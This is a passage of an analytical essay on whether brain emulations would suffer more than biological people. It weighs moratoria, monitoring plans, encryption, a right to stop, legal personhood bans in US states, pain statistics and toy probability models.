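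Accidents are less of a worry with emulation, because slicing and imaging a human brain has to be done deliberately. A scan would also require thousands of microscopes, which would be hard to hide from inspectors. Once a scan exists, though, inspectors have to control a file. Butlin and Lappas advise against publishing the full technical details of a system that its makers believe is conscious. With an emulation, the scan is the dangerous detail, and the makers of the male fly map put their scan online for anyone to download. Chomanski adds that a complete ban could leave the field to unscrupulous people on a black market.

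*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) supports a narrower ban, until 2050, on research explicitly aimed at conscious AI. It argues that the ban probably wouldn't set off a race to evade it, because the benefits of conscious AI are unclear. That reasoning doesn't apply to emulation, whose benefits are clear to a dying person who wants to survive or an employer who wants a thousand copies of a good engineer.

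Support for a pause is fairly broad among people who study the question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about a moratorium on creating any conscious computer system, emulations included, until 2040. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. However, the survey probably over-represents people who already take digital minds seriously, and Caviola and Saad told respondents to ignore whether anyone could enforce the ban.

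Some of them pointed out that delay could make digital minds arrive more abruptly. Suppose a ban on emulation ends when a subjective year costs $7 in electricity. An operator could then run a million copies of the first successful emulation for $7 million a year, the price of a single copy in the earlier example. Society would have to deal with all these copies without having had any practice with a few expensive emulations first.

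### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Saad and Bradley would allow some digital minds and forbid the rest. Their plan has three steps:

1. *Access.* Before building an advanced system, developers establish that the dancing qualia argument links it to a normally functioning human. People can then infer what it feels from what its parts are doing.
2. *Monitor.* Developers find out which states the system is likely to enter when they use it.
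3. *Prevent.* They keep it out of any state that goes with suffering in humans, whether the sign is a complaint, a movement or a pattern of brain activity.

To carry out the last step, an operator could keep distressing inputs away from the emulation or change how it processes them. The operator couldn't simply delete its pain circuits, because the emulation would then no longer match a normally functioning human, and nobody could be confident about what it felt.

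The plan favours emulation because an emulation copies a human brain by design. A chatbot built by machine learning may work so differently from a brain that its states match no human ones, so a monitor would have nothing to look for. Saad and Bradley conclude that there is a moral reason to pursue emulation ahead of other routes to advanced AI, and that the other routes are morally risky. Metzinger would ban the technology they recommend as safer. Their advice is also hard to follow because machine learning is far ahead. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey rated brain simulations the most likely of computer systems to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

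Saad and Bradley admit that checking a system in advance would be very difficult. Developers couldn't test the link to a human by building the intermediate systems, because the plan forbids creating advanced systems that haven't passed the check. They would instead have to rely on theory, backed by experiments on neurons and chips. The plan is also so restrictive that many developers might ignore it, though it could still reduce suffering wherever people followed it.

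To make the plan less restrictive, Saad and Bradley consider changing how strongly an emulation feels things. Let *v* be the valence a human would feel, from −10 for agony to +10 for bliss, and *v*′ the valence the emulation feels. Engineers could shrink the bad half of the scale or shift the whole scale upwards:

shrink: *v*′ = *v*/10 whenever *v* is below zero

shift: *v*′ = *v* + 10

One possible safeguard would shrink an emulation's range of suffering, so that the worst agony would rate only −1 on a scale where negative numbers mean suffering. Another would shift all its experiences upward on that scale. A toothache would then be pleasant, but less so than a walk in the sun, and the emulation would still choose the walk. Nobody knows how to make either change. If the shift also made an emulated woman enjoy remembering her husband's funeral, her son might doubt that the company that emulated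 her had brought back his mother.

They also consider approving systems in small steps, each differing slightly from the last approved one, for example by having 1 percent more memory. Seventy such steps would double the memory. But they accept that each step away from a human brain could weaken the evidence about what the system feels, so a more permissive plan is less reliable.

Even the strict plan would be hard to apply to the woman on the server. She wakes up, learns that she has died, and is frightened. To prevent this, the company would have to control what she finds out or alter how she reacts, which means using the same power that makes her vulnerable. The response would also have to be automatic, because if she runs at 1,000 times normal speed and a technician takes a minute to answer an alarm, she will have suffered for nearly 17 hours.

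The plan helps most against accidents and neglect by an operator who means well. A malicious operator could use the same monitor to confirm that an emulation was in pain. Metzinger credits Magnus Vinding with a similar warning, that research on suffering could teach cruel people to cause it more effectively. The plan also forbids running faulty emulations, but a company might discover that a scan was faulty only by running it.

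### Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware

Engineers could try to keep an untrustworthy operator out of the emulation. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, suggests "encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant special purpose hardware" as possible ways to protect an emulation's privacy.

Ordinary encryption scrambles a stored file, but a computer has to unscramble the file to run it. A tamper-resistant processor unscrambles it only inside the chip, and can send the woman's son a signed statement of which program it is running. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it, so the operator's machines would run every step of the woman's life without anyone at the company being able to read her thoughts.

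| Protection | What it hides from the operator | Rough cost today | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Saved copies, if someone else holds the key | Very little | Read and change the emulation while it runs |
| Tamper-resistant processor | The running emulation as well, unless someone breaks into the chip | Often less than 10 percent extra computing | Pause it, slow it, cut off its inputs, switch it off |
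| Homomorphic encryption | The running emulation, even from someone who opens the machine | Often thousands of times more computing | All of the above, and possibly alter it blindly |

For now, homomorphic encryption is far too expensive for this purpose. If it required a thousand times as much computing, the $7 million subjective year would cost $7 billion. A human-sized model that already ran a hundred times slower than a brain would need about 270 years on the same hardware to simulate one day.

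Encryption also hides the numbers without guaranteeing that the operator runs the agreed program. An operator who knew which encrypted numbers represented the pain circuits could multiply them by ten without reading them. The operator wouldn't see the emulated person react, but she could still be in agony. Cryptographers have ways to prove that a computer ran the agreed program, but these would add to the computing required.

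Tamper-resistant processors are much closer to practical use, and cloud companies already rent them out. Their weakness is that the operator has physical access to the machine. Security researchers have extracted secrets from several such processors, in some cases using that kind of access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The woman would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Encryption works best against thieves. A kidnapper who steals a woman's encrypted scan without the key can't run it, so he can't hurt her or use her to threaten her son. But somebody has to hold the key. If her son loses it, she might keep running with no way to hear from anyone, and nobody could look inside to see whether she was suffering, which is the opposite of what Saad and Bradley's plan requires. One compromise would be a monitor inside the protected chip that reported only whether she was in distress,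 although its designers would first have to know how to recognise distress.

No form of encryption prevents an operator from shutting down an emulated person or copying her file without reading it. The operator could save her encrypted state on Monday and run it again on Friday. A tamper-resistant chip can prevent this by keeping a counter and rejecting any state older than the last one it ran. But chips fail, and the operator would want some way to restore her on a new one. Whoever controls that recovery procedure can also use it to restart her from an old copy.

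### A right to stop

The obvious remedy for Story's trap situations is to give each emulation a command to end its own run and require the operator to obey it. That would have been enough for the man whose virtual world ran for 500,000 subjective years, as long as the company kept no copy of him.

If the company did keep a copy, it could start him again. Suppose it restores the same saved state *n* times, and each time he suffers for a period *T* before giving the command:

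total suffering = *n* × *T*

An emulated person's right to stop limits how long each run lasts (*T*) but not how many times the company can run him (*n*). He wouldn't remember having stopped before, so he would have to reach the same decision in every run. If that took him a year and the company restarted him a thousand times, he would suffer for a thousand years in total, even though he used his right to stop every time.

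A right to stop therefore has to include a right to have saved copies destroyed. Nobody can prove that no copy exists, but encryption would help. If every copy were encrypted with the same key, and that key existed only inside a tamper-resistant chip, destroying the key would make all the copies useless. This would fail if anyone had made an unencrypted copy, or had kept the original scan or enough of the preserved brain to scan again.

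If one of a hundred running copies of the woman wants to stop and the other ninety-nine enjoy their lives, she can't reasonably demand that the company delete them too. But someone could copy any of them, and the new copy could suffer as she did. Her right could cover the stored files from her own run, and each of the others could decide for herself.

An emulation could also be shut down too soon. A woman who has just woken up on a server might ask to die in her first terrified hour and feel differently a month later. A waiting period would protect her, but it would have to be measured in subjective time, because at 1,000 times normal speed she would experience one calendar week as about 19 years.

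An emulation that can't communicate can't give the command to stop. For such cases, the machine could instead pause unless the emulation regularly asks to continue. This would relieve a mute emulation in pain and do little harm to a contented one, since staff can investigate and restart it. The rule still depends on honest operators, because a dishonest one could forge the request or alter the emulation's mind so that it never wanted to stop.

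### Licences, review boards and protection agencies

Every safeguard described so far needs someone to make the operator comply. Chomanski returns to Balthasar and the genie's child to ask which institutions could do this. The just world doesn't need such institutions, and they don't help in the cruel world because the inspectors enjoy cruelty too. Most people in our world are self-interested, though some are saints and some are sadists. Chomanski concludes that protecting emulations has to be in people's own interest, and that this applies to regulators as much as to scientists.

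Chomanski doubts that the usual institutions would protect emulations. A licence to create them would be worth money and prestige, so interested companies would try to influence who got one. Inspectors could monitor emulations as social workers monitor families, but several studies found that mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Researchers lack workable measures of success for the review boards that approve experiments on people. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and critics say officials enforce it poorly. Voters could in theory correct bad policies, but Chomanski doubts they would learn or care enough about emulations to do so.

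This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because not knowing how well review boards work doesn't show that they fail. U.S. law began requiring them in 1974, after the public learned of the Tuskegee syphilis study, and such a study would be much harder to run openly today. Emulations might also be easier to inspect than families, since software can keep a complete record of what happened to them.

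Chomanski's alternative is a market in which emulations would earn money and pay private agencies to protect them. The agencies would compete for customers, so an emulation unhappy with one could switch to another. Agencies would also have a reason to search for mistreated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

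This could work for a well-paid emulated engineer who can make phone calls, but it is much less promising for an emulation without an income. If copying pushes wages down to the cost of running an emulation, as Hanson expects, a worker has nothing left to spend on protection. She could refuse to work without it, but her employer could copy someone who didn't insist on it. The damaged emulations that most need help may be unable to work at all.

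The woman could pay an agency before she died, and Chomanski notes that this would make things easier if uploading preserves identity. But the agency would then have her money whether or not it ever checked on her, and she might be unable to complain or leave as a dissatisfied customer normally would.

An emulation with no outside contact couldn't hire an agency, so an agency would have to find her. Chomanski suggests looking for secret laboratories by their energy use. A 10-megawatt emulation would be easy to notice this way, but one that cost $7 a year to run would draw only about 10 watts, as much as an LED light bulb. Even an agency that found her could move her to safety only if the operator released her file, and the agency would then be her new operator.

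For animal emulations, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski proposes letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This seems a better model for a human who is poor, mute or isolated than the agencies are. If *q* is the chance that someone catches a negligent operator, *D* the damages and *S* what the operator saves by neglect, then suing deters neglect when:

*qD* > *S*

If skipping an hourly check saves $30 a year and the chance of being caught is 1 percent, damages above $3,000 would be enough to deter it. Someone hurting a stolen copy for pleasure might be harder to deter, because the benefit to him isn't financial. Chomanski also notes that people who earn money from lawsuits would profit from the abuse, and suggests that companies insuring operators against such claims might help limit this.

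### What the law would allow

An emulation would have to be a legal person to sue, own property or sign a contract in its own name. Sandberg proposes that emulations own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. That would now be impossible or nearly so in several US states. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, consciousness or both. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

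*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, land, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. The act defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but doesn't define artificial intelligence.

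An emulated human would probably fall under this law, because a program that reasons and talks is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. The woman's lawyer could reply that her intelligence isn't artificial, since it developed in a human brain and the company only copied it. But the judge could then rely on the term "an inanimate object", which describes a server well. The last item, any other nonhuman member of a "taxonomic domain", wouldn't apply, because biologists use domains to classify living things. Her best argument would be that she *is* the woman who died, and therefore human, but she would have to persuade the court that a person can leave her body and still belong to a biological species.

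The other laws raise the same question. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho's act also covers nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, and that lawmakers in Idaho and Utah seem to have wanted to limit personhood to *Homo sapiens*. In April 2026, Tennessee's governor signed a bill (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026) that excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). If a court there treated the woman as AI, deleting her against her will would probably not count as homicide.

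The lawmakers were probably not thinking about emulated people. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and mentioned people trying to marry AI companions. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces Washington's bill to a local vote that gave a river legal rights. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven categories, so the same doubts about wording would arise there. A judge who considered the lawmakers' purpose might make an exception for the woman, but one who followed the text probably wouldn't.

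The law could protect an emulation without granting it personhood. Utah also denies personhood to animals, yet cruelty to animals is still a crime there. The legislature could likewise forbid cruelty to emulations and let a human guardian sue for them. A trust run by people could own the servers, though the woman would then depend on the trustees as well as the company.

Bills that deny that AI systems are conscious could do more harm. Under Ohio's House Bill 469, the law would not consider any AI system conscious or self-aware, and Missouri's bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law. An operator accused of torturing the woman could argue that, legally, she could not suffer. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports that an Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from owning property, which would rule out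 Sandberg's proposal.

Supporters of a ban on personhood reasonably worry that companies will blame their software for harm. If an emulated accountant were a legal person, her operator could order her to commit fraud and then hold her responsible for it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that courts can already hold several parties responsible, so a permanent ban isn't needed. The Regulatory Review suggests that these bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a new scientific assessment trigger a review. None of the bills it examined has such a clause. A legislature can still repeal its own ban, but emulations don't vote, so someone else would have to ask for the repeal.

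Personhood could also conflict with a right to stop. Most US states make it a crime to help someone die. If one of them recognised the woman as a person, a company that switched her off and destroyed her copies at her request might face prosecution, so lawmakers would have to write an exception for emulations that want to stop.

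## Whether suffering is more or less likely than in biological life

None of these safeguards is fully reliable, but that alone doesn't make emulation worse than biological life. The woman on the company's server was dying of an illness when she signed her contract, and people who are never uploaded also suffer a good deal.

### Pain in ordinary lives and near death

The US government regularly surveys adults about pain, which it counts as chronic if they have had it on most days or every day for three months. In *Chronic Pain and High-impact Chronic Pain in U.S. Adults, 2023*, Lucas and Sohi (2024) found that 24.3 percent of adults had chronic pain and 8.5 percent had high-impact chronic pain, which also limits a person's life or work on most days. Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026), in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, put the share with chronic pain at 20.8 percent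 in 2025 but gave no figure for high-impact chronic pain.

The apparent fall since 2023 may not be real. The survey's sample design changed in 2025, and NCHS's *Technical Notes for Interactive Summary Health Statistics* (2026) list this among the changes to consider when comparing years. The share with chronic pain was 20.4 percent in 2019, and *Chronic Pain Among Adults* reports 20.9 percent for 2021, so the 2023 figure may have been unusually high. The survey also leaves out people in nursing homes and long-stay hospitals, who probably have more pain than average.

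Pain is most common in the last days of life. Hedman, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Pain prevalence and pain relief in end-of-life care*, studied 315,000 people in Sweden who died of cancer, heart failure, dementia or chronic lung disease. Staff reported pain in the last week for 76 percent and severe pain for 29 percent. Treatment relieved the pain completely for 78 percent of those who had it, and partly for nearly all the rest. However, staff made these reports after each death, and many patients had become unable to say how they felt.

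Other studies give different figures because they measure different things in different patients. In Ontario, *Severe pain at the end of life* (Hagarty, Bush and colleagues, 2020) reports severe daily pain in 17.2 percent of 20,349 people in their last 30 days, and no pain in 30 percent. All of them had applied for long-term home care, and they made up only 5.5 percent of the province's deaths. In Japan, *High prevalence of severe pain is associated with low opioid availability* reports severe to intolerable pain in 38 percent of 665 cancer patients in their last month of life.

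The worst period is often short. *Musculoskeletal pain in older adults at the end-of-life* describes an American study in which pain stayed steady for most of the last two years of life and rose only in the last four months, before death ended it. Among people without arthritis, the share in pain rose from about 14 percent to 26 percent.

In a small Dutch study, *Symptoms, unbearability and the nature of suffering in terminal cancer patients*, a quarter of the patients found their pain unbearable, while 45 percent found it unbearable to depend on others. An emulation wouldn't have cancer, but it would depend on others even more than these patients did.

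### Pain as an alarm

Pain evolved to protect the body. People born unable to feel pain wear out their joints, partly because they never feel the slight discomfort that makes other people shift position (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019, *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*).

Bodies also produce a lot of pain that does no good. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why evolution would favour this. Let *p* be the chance that something is really damaging the body, *H* the harm from ignoring real damage, and *C* the cost of a painful alarm. The alarm is worth raising when:

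*pH* > *C*

If ignoring real damage does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the body does best to respond with pain whenever the chance of damage is above 1 percent. When the chance is just above that, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. This helps explain why people can often take painkillers safely. But some of the pain that drugs remove is useful, and people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster.

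Pain can also reinforce itself. After repeated injuries, the nervous system lowers its threshold for pain, which gives extra protection in a dangerous place. But a lower threshold means more pain, which can lower the threshold again. Nesse and Schulkin suggest that such loops cause some chronic pain.

An emulation in a virtual world has no joints to wear out, so for bodily pain *H* is close to zero and hardly any alarm is worth raising. But the emulation would still have its pain circuits, because they are part of the brain the company copied. If the woman spent her last week in severe pain, a faithful copy might wake up with its pain threshold still set for a body with cancer.

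### Comparing the two factor by factor

| Factor | Biological life | Emulation | Which is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Common, especially late in life | No tumours or infections, though a poor scan can cause faults | Emulation |
| Ageing | High-impact chronic pain affects 3% of US adults under 30 and 13.5% of those over 64 | The program doesn't age, and the operator can replace worn hardware | Emulation |
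| Control of pain | Drugs, often with side effects | The operator can adjust the circuits directly, if it knows which ones | Emulation |
| Repair | Many injuries are permanent | The operator can restore a healthy backup | Emulation |
| Natural end | Death | None, unless the program fails or someone stops it | Biological life |
| Copying | Not possible | Thousands of copies can share the same pain | Biological life |
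| Secrecy | A captive needs food and space, and may escape | A stolen copy can run unseen on a private computer | Biological life |
| Legal status | A person in law | Possibly no standing, as in several US states | Biological life |
| Dependence | Greatest in infancy, illness and old age | Total and permanent | Biological life |

The advantages of emulation mostly make an ordinary life more comfortable. The disadvantages matter little while things go well, but they can make a disaster last much longer or happen to many more minds. Because they affect different parts of the risk, counting the advantages and disadvantages wouldn't settle whether suffering is more likely than in biological life.

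Emulations free of disease would still have many reasons to suffer. Norris and colleagues report that 12.5 percent of American adults regularly felt worried, nervous or anxious in 2025, and 4.5 percent regularly felt depressed. Some of that comes from illness, but much of it comes from work, money and other people, which could trouble emulations too. Emulations would also have new worries, such as whether the company running them will stay in business.

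The ability to copy and repair emulations could make suffering either less or more likely than in biological life. A doctor has to treat patients one at a time, but an engineer who learned how to stop a certain kind of headache could quickly apply the fix to a million similar emulations. A bad update would spread just as easily. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. A crash might be painless for an emulation, but an error in its circuits for pain or fear would not be.

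### Would operators use their power to remove pain?

An operator that can remove pain won't necessarily do it. Someone has to notice the pain, know which change would stop it, and care enough to make the change. If each of these is 90 percent likely once the earlier ones are in place, the chance of relief is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

More than a quarter of the emulations in pain would get no help, even though each step usually succeeds.

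Medicine offers some evidence on how people use this kind of power. In Hedman's study, Swedish doctors had prescribed an injectable opioid, ready for use, to 97 percent of the cancer patients, but nearly a quarter of the cancer patients with pain still got only partial relief. This is a good record, and it comes from a rich country that treats pain relief as a duty and sets targets for it.

The world as a whole does much worse. *Evaluating the measurement properties of the Hindi Integrated Palliative Care Outcome Scale* cites an estimate that more than 73 million people had serious health-related suffering in 2021, up 74 percent since 1990. Scimex's *Global demand for palliative care has risen by 74%* explains that suffering counts as serious when a person needs professional help to relieve it. In many of these cases, a known treatment would help, but the patient can't get it.

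Emulations might be easier to help than patients in poor countries because they need no clinic or morphine, and a single change could last for years. Like Hanson, some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought happier digital minds might be more productive. Others expected companies to design them to be useful and leave their welfare to chance.

The simplest arrangement might be to let the emulation control its own pain. Hospitals do something similar with pumps that give morphine when the patient presses a button, up to a safe limit. An emulation with such a control wouldn't need anyone to notice that it was suffering. The control would also need a limit, because a person who could switch off every unpleasant feeling might stop caring about anything else. But like a right to stop, it wouldn't protect an emulation from a dishonest operator or help one too damaged to use it.

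Operators would probably remove much of the pain of customers who can complain and whose business they want to keep. They are less likely to help the emulations that suffer most, such as one that can't speak or one that everyone has forgotten.

### A toy model of typical and average lives

This difference makes it possible for a typical emulated life to contain less suffering than a biological one while the average contains more. The toy model below shows how. It counts only years of severe suffering, and its numbers are invented:

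- A biological life contains 4 years.
- An ordinary emulated life contains 0.4 years.
- An emulated life in a trap situation contains 500,000 years, the length of the ordeal in Story's example.

If *p* is the chance that an emulation ends up in a trap, then:

average emulated life = (1 − *p*) × 0.4 + *p* × 500,000

This equals the biological figure when:

*p* = (4 − 0.4) ÷ (500,000 − 0.4) ≈ 0.0000072

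That is about 7 in a million. At that rate, 999,993 of every million emulated people suffer a tenth as much as a biological person, and the other seven suffer so much that the average is about the same as in biological life. If traps are any more common, average suffering is higher than in biological life, even though almost every emulated person suffers less.

Biological averages can't behave this way because nobody lives long enough. The longest human life on record was 122 years, about thirty times the 4 years in the model, whereas a trapped emulation suffers more than a million times as long as an ordinary one.

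The figure of 4 years is plausible. If 8.5 percent of adults have high-impact chronic pain at any one time, and adulthood lasts about 60 years, the average adult has it for about five years. This is a rough estimate, since such pain isn't always severe and grief and depression are left out. No comparable evidence supports the 0.4 or the 500,000. Also, the man in Story's example was desperately bored, which may not count as severe suffering for all that time.

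Changing one number at a time shows which of the guesses matter:

| Change to the model | Chance of a trap at which the averages are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 7 in a million |
| Ordinary emulated life has no severe suffering | 8 in a million |
| Ordinary emulated life has 3.6 years | 0.8 in a million |
| Biological life has 10 years | 19 in a million |
| Only a tenth of the time in a trap is severe suffering | 72 in a million |
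| The trap lasts 500 years | 0.7 percent |
| The trap lasts 50 years | 7.3 percent |

The result is very sensitive to how long emulations stay trapped, but barely changes even if ordinary emulated life is perfect. Suppose a trapped emulation has a 2 percent chance of getting out each calendar year, because the company fails, the hardware breaks or somebody notices. It would stay trapped for 50 calendar years on average. At normal speed, about one emulation in fourteen would have to be in a trap before the average reached the biological level. At 10,000 times normal speed, a trapped emulation would experience those 50 years as 500,000. The pessimistic result therefore depends heavily on trapped emulations running very fast, which takes a lot of hardware, or on nobody intervening for an extremely long time.

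Even someone who thinks emulations are probably not conscious could expect more suffering from them, on average, than from biological lives. If the chance that emulations are conscious is 10 percent, their expected suffering is a tenth of what it would be if they were certainly conscious, and the threshold rises to only about 79 in a million.

Copying can also change the average without changing anybody's life. Suppose a company uploads a million people and one of them ends up in a trap. The average suffering is 0.9 years per person. With a thousand copies of the trapped person in the same trap, the average rises to about 500 years. If the company instead makes a thousand copies of everyone else, the average falls to almost exactly 0.4 years, but the trapped person suffers just as much as before. So the average could be low even when there is a large amount of suffering.

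### Whether tiny probabilities should decide anything

A seven-in-a-million chance is roughly an average American's risk of dying on the road in any three weeks, and most people think that risk is high enough to justify wearing a seat belt.

If there are many emulations, a small chance for each can make it almost certain that some of them end up in a trap. With a million emulations that each have a separate 7.2 in a million chance, the chance that at least one is trapped is:

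1 − (1 − 0.0000072)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.999

As with the laboratory's emulated mice, though, the chances may not be independent. If one company's policy decides what happens to all million, then most likely nobody is trapped, but there is a tiny chance that everybody is. Anyone who tries to prevent the suffering is then guarding against something that will almost certainly never happen.

Reasoning about such chances can go badly wrong. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to hurt a vast number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You are nearly sure he is lying, but if you decide by multiplying the harm by its probability, he can always name a number of victims large enough to make you hand it over. The toy model has the same weakness. If someone objects that 7 in a million is too high, a pessimist can propose a trap that lasts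 500 million years, for which a chance of 7 in a billion is enough.

Whether this reply works depends on how quickly traps become less likely as they get longer. Suppose that a trap lasting more than 1,000 years is a tenth as likely as one lasting more than 100, and that the chance keeps falling tenfold for every tenfold increase in length. Then traps of 1,000 to 10,000 years add as much to the average as traps of 100 to 1,000 years. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the average has no limit. If the chance instead falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in length, each range adds only a tenth as much as the one before, and the longest traps add very little to the average.

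If the chance of release is a steady 2 percent each year, the chance that a trap lasts falls even faster. About 1 in 24,000 traps would last 500 calendar years, and fewer than 1 in 500 million would last 1,000. This is a good reason not to let imagined cases of endless suffering dominate the calculation, but it doesn't rule out Story's example, which requires only 50 calendar years.

Ignoring very small probabilities is one way to avoid the mugger, but people can divide a risk into pieces small enough to ignore. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about a similar chance of dying before tomorrow. If a hundred companies each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of trapping their customers, every one of them can ignore the risk under Buffon's rule, even though the chance that at least one traps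 its customers is about 1 in 200.

It seems better to ask what evidence supports the probability estimate. The mugger in Pascal's mugging offers only his word, whereas people can understand how an emulation might become trapped in suffering through ordinary motives such as profit or ordinary failures such as neglect. That justifies inexpensive precautions, such as having someone check regularly on every running emulation, but it doesn't show that the average emulation would suffer more than a person does, because nobody can tell whether the chance of a trap is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

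### Better and worse than any human life

The same arithmetic can also make emulation look appealing. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have far better lives than people do. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might qualify partly because they could need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

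Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that engineers might create minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human torments. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much, so natural selection favoured extreme pain over extreme pleasure. It also made pleasure depend on need, so that food tastes best to the hungry. Engineers wouldn't have to follow that pattern. Shulman and Bostrom offer this as speculation, and it assumes that the strength of a feeling roughly matches how strongly it drives behaviour.

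Saad and Bradley draw the opposite conclusion from the range of possible minds. Because the range is so large, they see little reason to think that the kinds of suffering people know are among the worst possible. They imagine a "disutility monster", a digital system that exists briefly but suffers so severely that its pain matters more than all other suffering in the world. Shulman and Bostrom also accept that misery beyond human experience might be possible.

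Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a feeling that takes up all of someone's attention could still be greater in a larger mind, because that mind might be "more conscious". Nobody knows how to test this idea, which would apply to agony as much as to bliss.

A faithful emulation of a human brain would have feelings within the human range, so it would be neither a super-beneficiary of this kind nor a disutility monster unless an operator altered it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes might destroy the person's identity. That would matter to a company that had promised the woman she would survive, but not to a torturer. Concern for identity therefore limits kind operators more than cruel ones in altering emulations, although there would probably be far more kind operators.

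Including joy in the toy model takes another guess. Let *q* be the chance that an emulation gets 500,000 years of bliss, and suppose it takes *k* years of bliss to make up for one year of severe suffering. Ignoring ordinary lives, the good outcomes outweigh the traps when:

*q* > *kp*

If *k* is 10, bliss has to be ten times as likely as a trap. It may well be, since far more people would pay for happiness than for misery. But some philosophers deny that one person's joy can make up for another's torment, and for them no value of *q* is high enough.

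### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts to imagine all the digital minds in existence ten years after the first one and rate their overall welfare from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

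The median of the 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4, so the experts leaned slightly towards a good outcome. About 20 percent expected welfare to be negative overall. Optimists said that developers could design minds to be happy, and that digital minds might be able to change their own unpleasant states. Pessimists cited abuse, dull and repetitive work, and suffering during training.

Most of the experts didn't expect super-beneficiaries to matter soon. Their median estimate was that 7.5 percent of all digital welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, and the most common estimate was zero. Some saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Caviola and Saad found that few respondents addressed the published arguments for super-beneficiaries, so some may not have known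 about those arguments.

These forecasts are only weak evidence about emulation. For both questions, the experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and such a system's experiences might be very different from those of a copied human brain. Most of the experts also had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities.

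The survey also had no question about whether digital minds would suffer more than people. A life can be good overall and still contain more suffering than another, and Caviola and Saad point out that a good total is compatible with catastrophes for some digital minds, as in human history. Under the same assumption about machine learning, the experts' median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within ten years of the first one. If 1 percent of that capacity were used for suffering, it would equal ten billion people doing nothing but suffer, more than are alive today.

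## Deciding on brain preservation when a bad revival is possible

The dying woman has to decide whether to sign the company's contract to preserve her own brain, and forecasts about trillions of digital minds don't help her much. If she signs, someone with her memories may one day wake up on a server, and that person may suffer. How much she should fear this for her own sake depends on whether that person would be *her*.

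### Whose suffering would it be?

The puzzle is easiest to see if the scan leaves her alive. Suppose a company scans the woman's brain on Monday without harming her and starts the emulation in the next room. On Tuesday a fault puts the emulation in severe pain, and the woman feels none of it. The emulation remembers walking into the clinic on Monday morning and believes it is the person who did.

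If a person survives having her brain scanned, it seems obvious that any pain her emulation feels is someone else's. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) turns this thought into a test. If a scientist tells you that an exact copy of you is running on a computer, but you experience nothing of life inside the computer, you will answer that nobody has uploaded you. On this view the emulation is only a copy, and the person has no more selfish reason to fear its pain than she would have to fear a twin's. The test is much less useful when the scan destroys the brain, as any realistic scan would, because the original person is no longer there to say that the upload failed, while the emulation will say that it worked.

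Other philosophers think a person is whoever carries on her memories, character and plans, so the emulation would be her. Taveira's thesis, *From Carbon to Silicon* (2025), defends the view that a person can survive through uploading. It opens with a patient, fatally injured in a car crash, who can choose either an upload that controls a new body or a dangerous transplant of the original brain. A patient who wants to survive needs some idea of what survival is to choose sensibly between them.

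Many people take a position in between. They think a person would survive if surgeons replaced her neurons with artificial ones a few at a time, but not if a company destroyed her brain and built a new one from the scan. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against this combination:

1. Suppose that both procedures end with exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.
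2. Scanning and rebuilding is equivalent to replacing every neuron in place at one instant, except that the new brain may be somewhere else.
3. Replacing every neuron at one instant is equivalent to replacing them slowly, except for the speed.
4. Neither place nor speed should decide whether a person survives.
5. So she survives all of these procedures or none of them.

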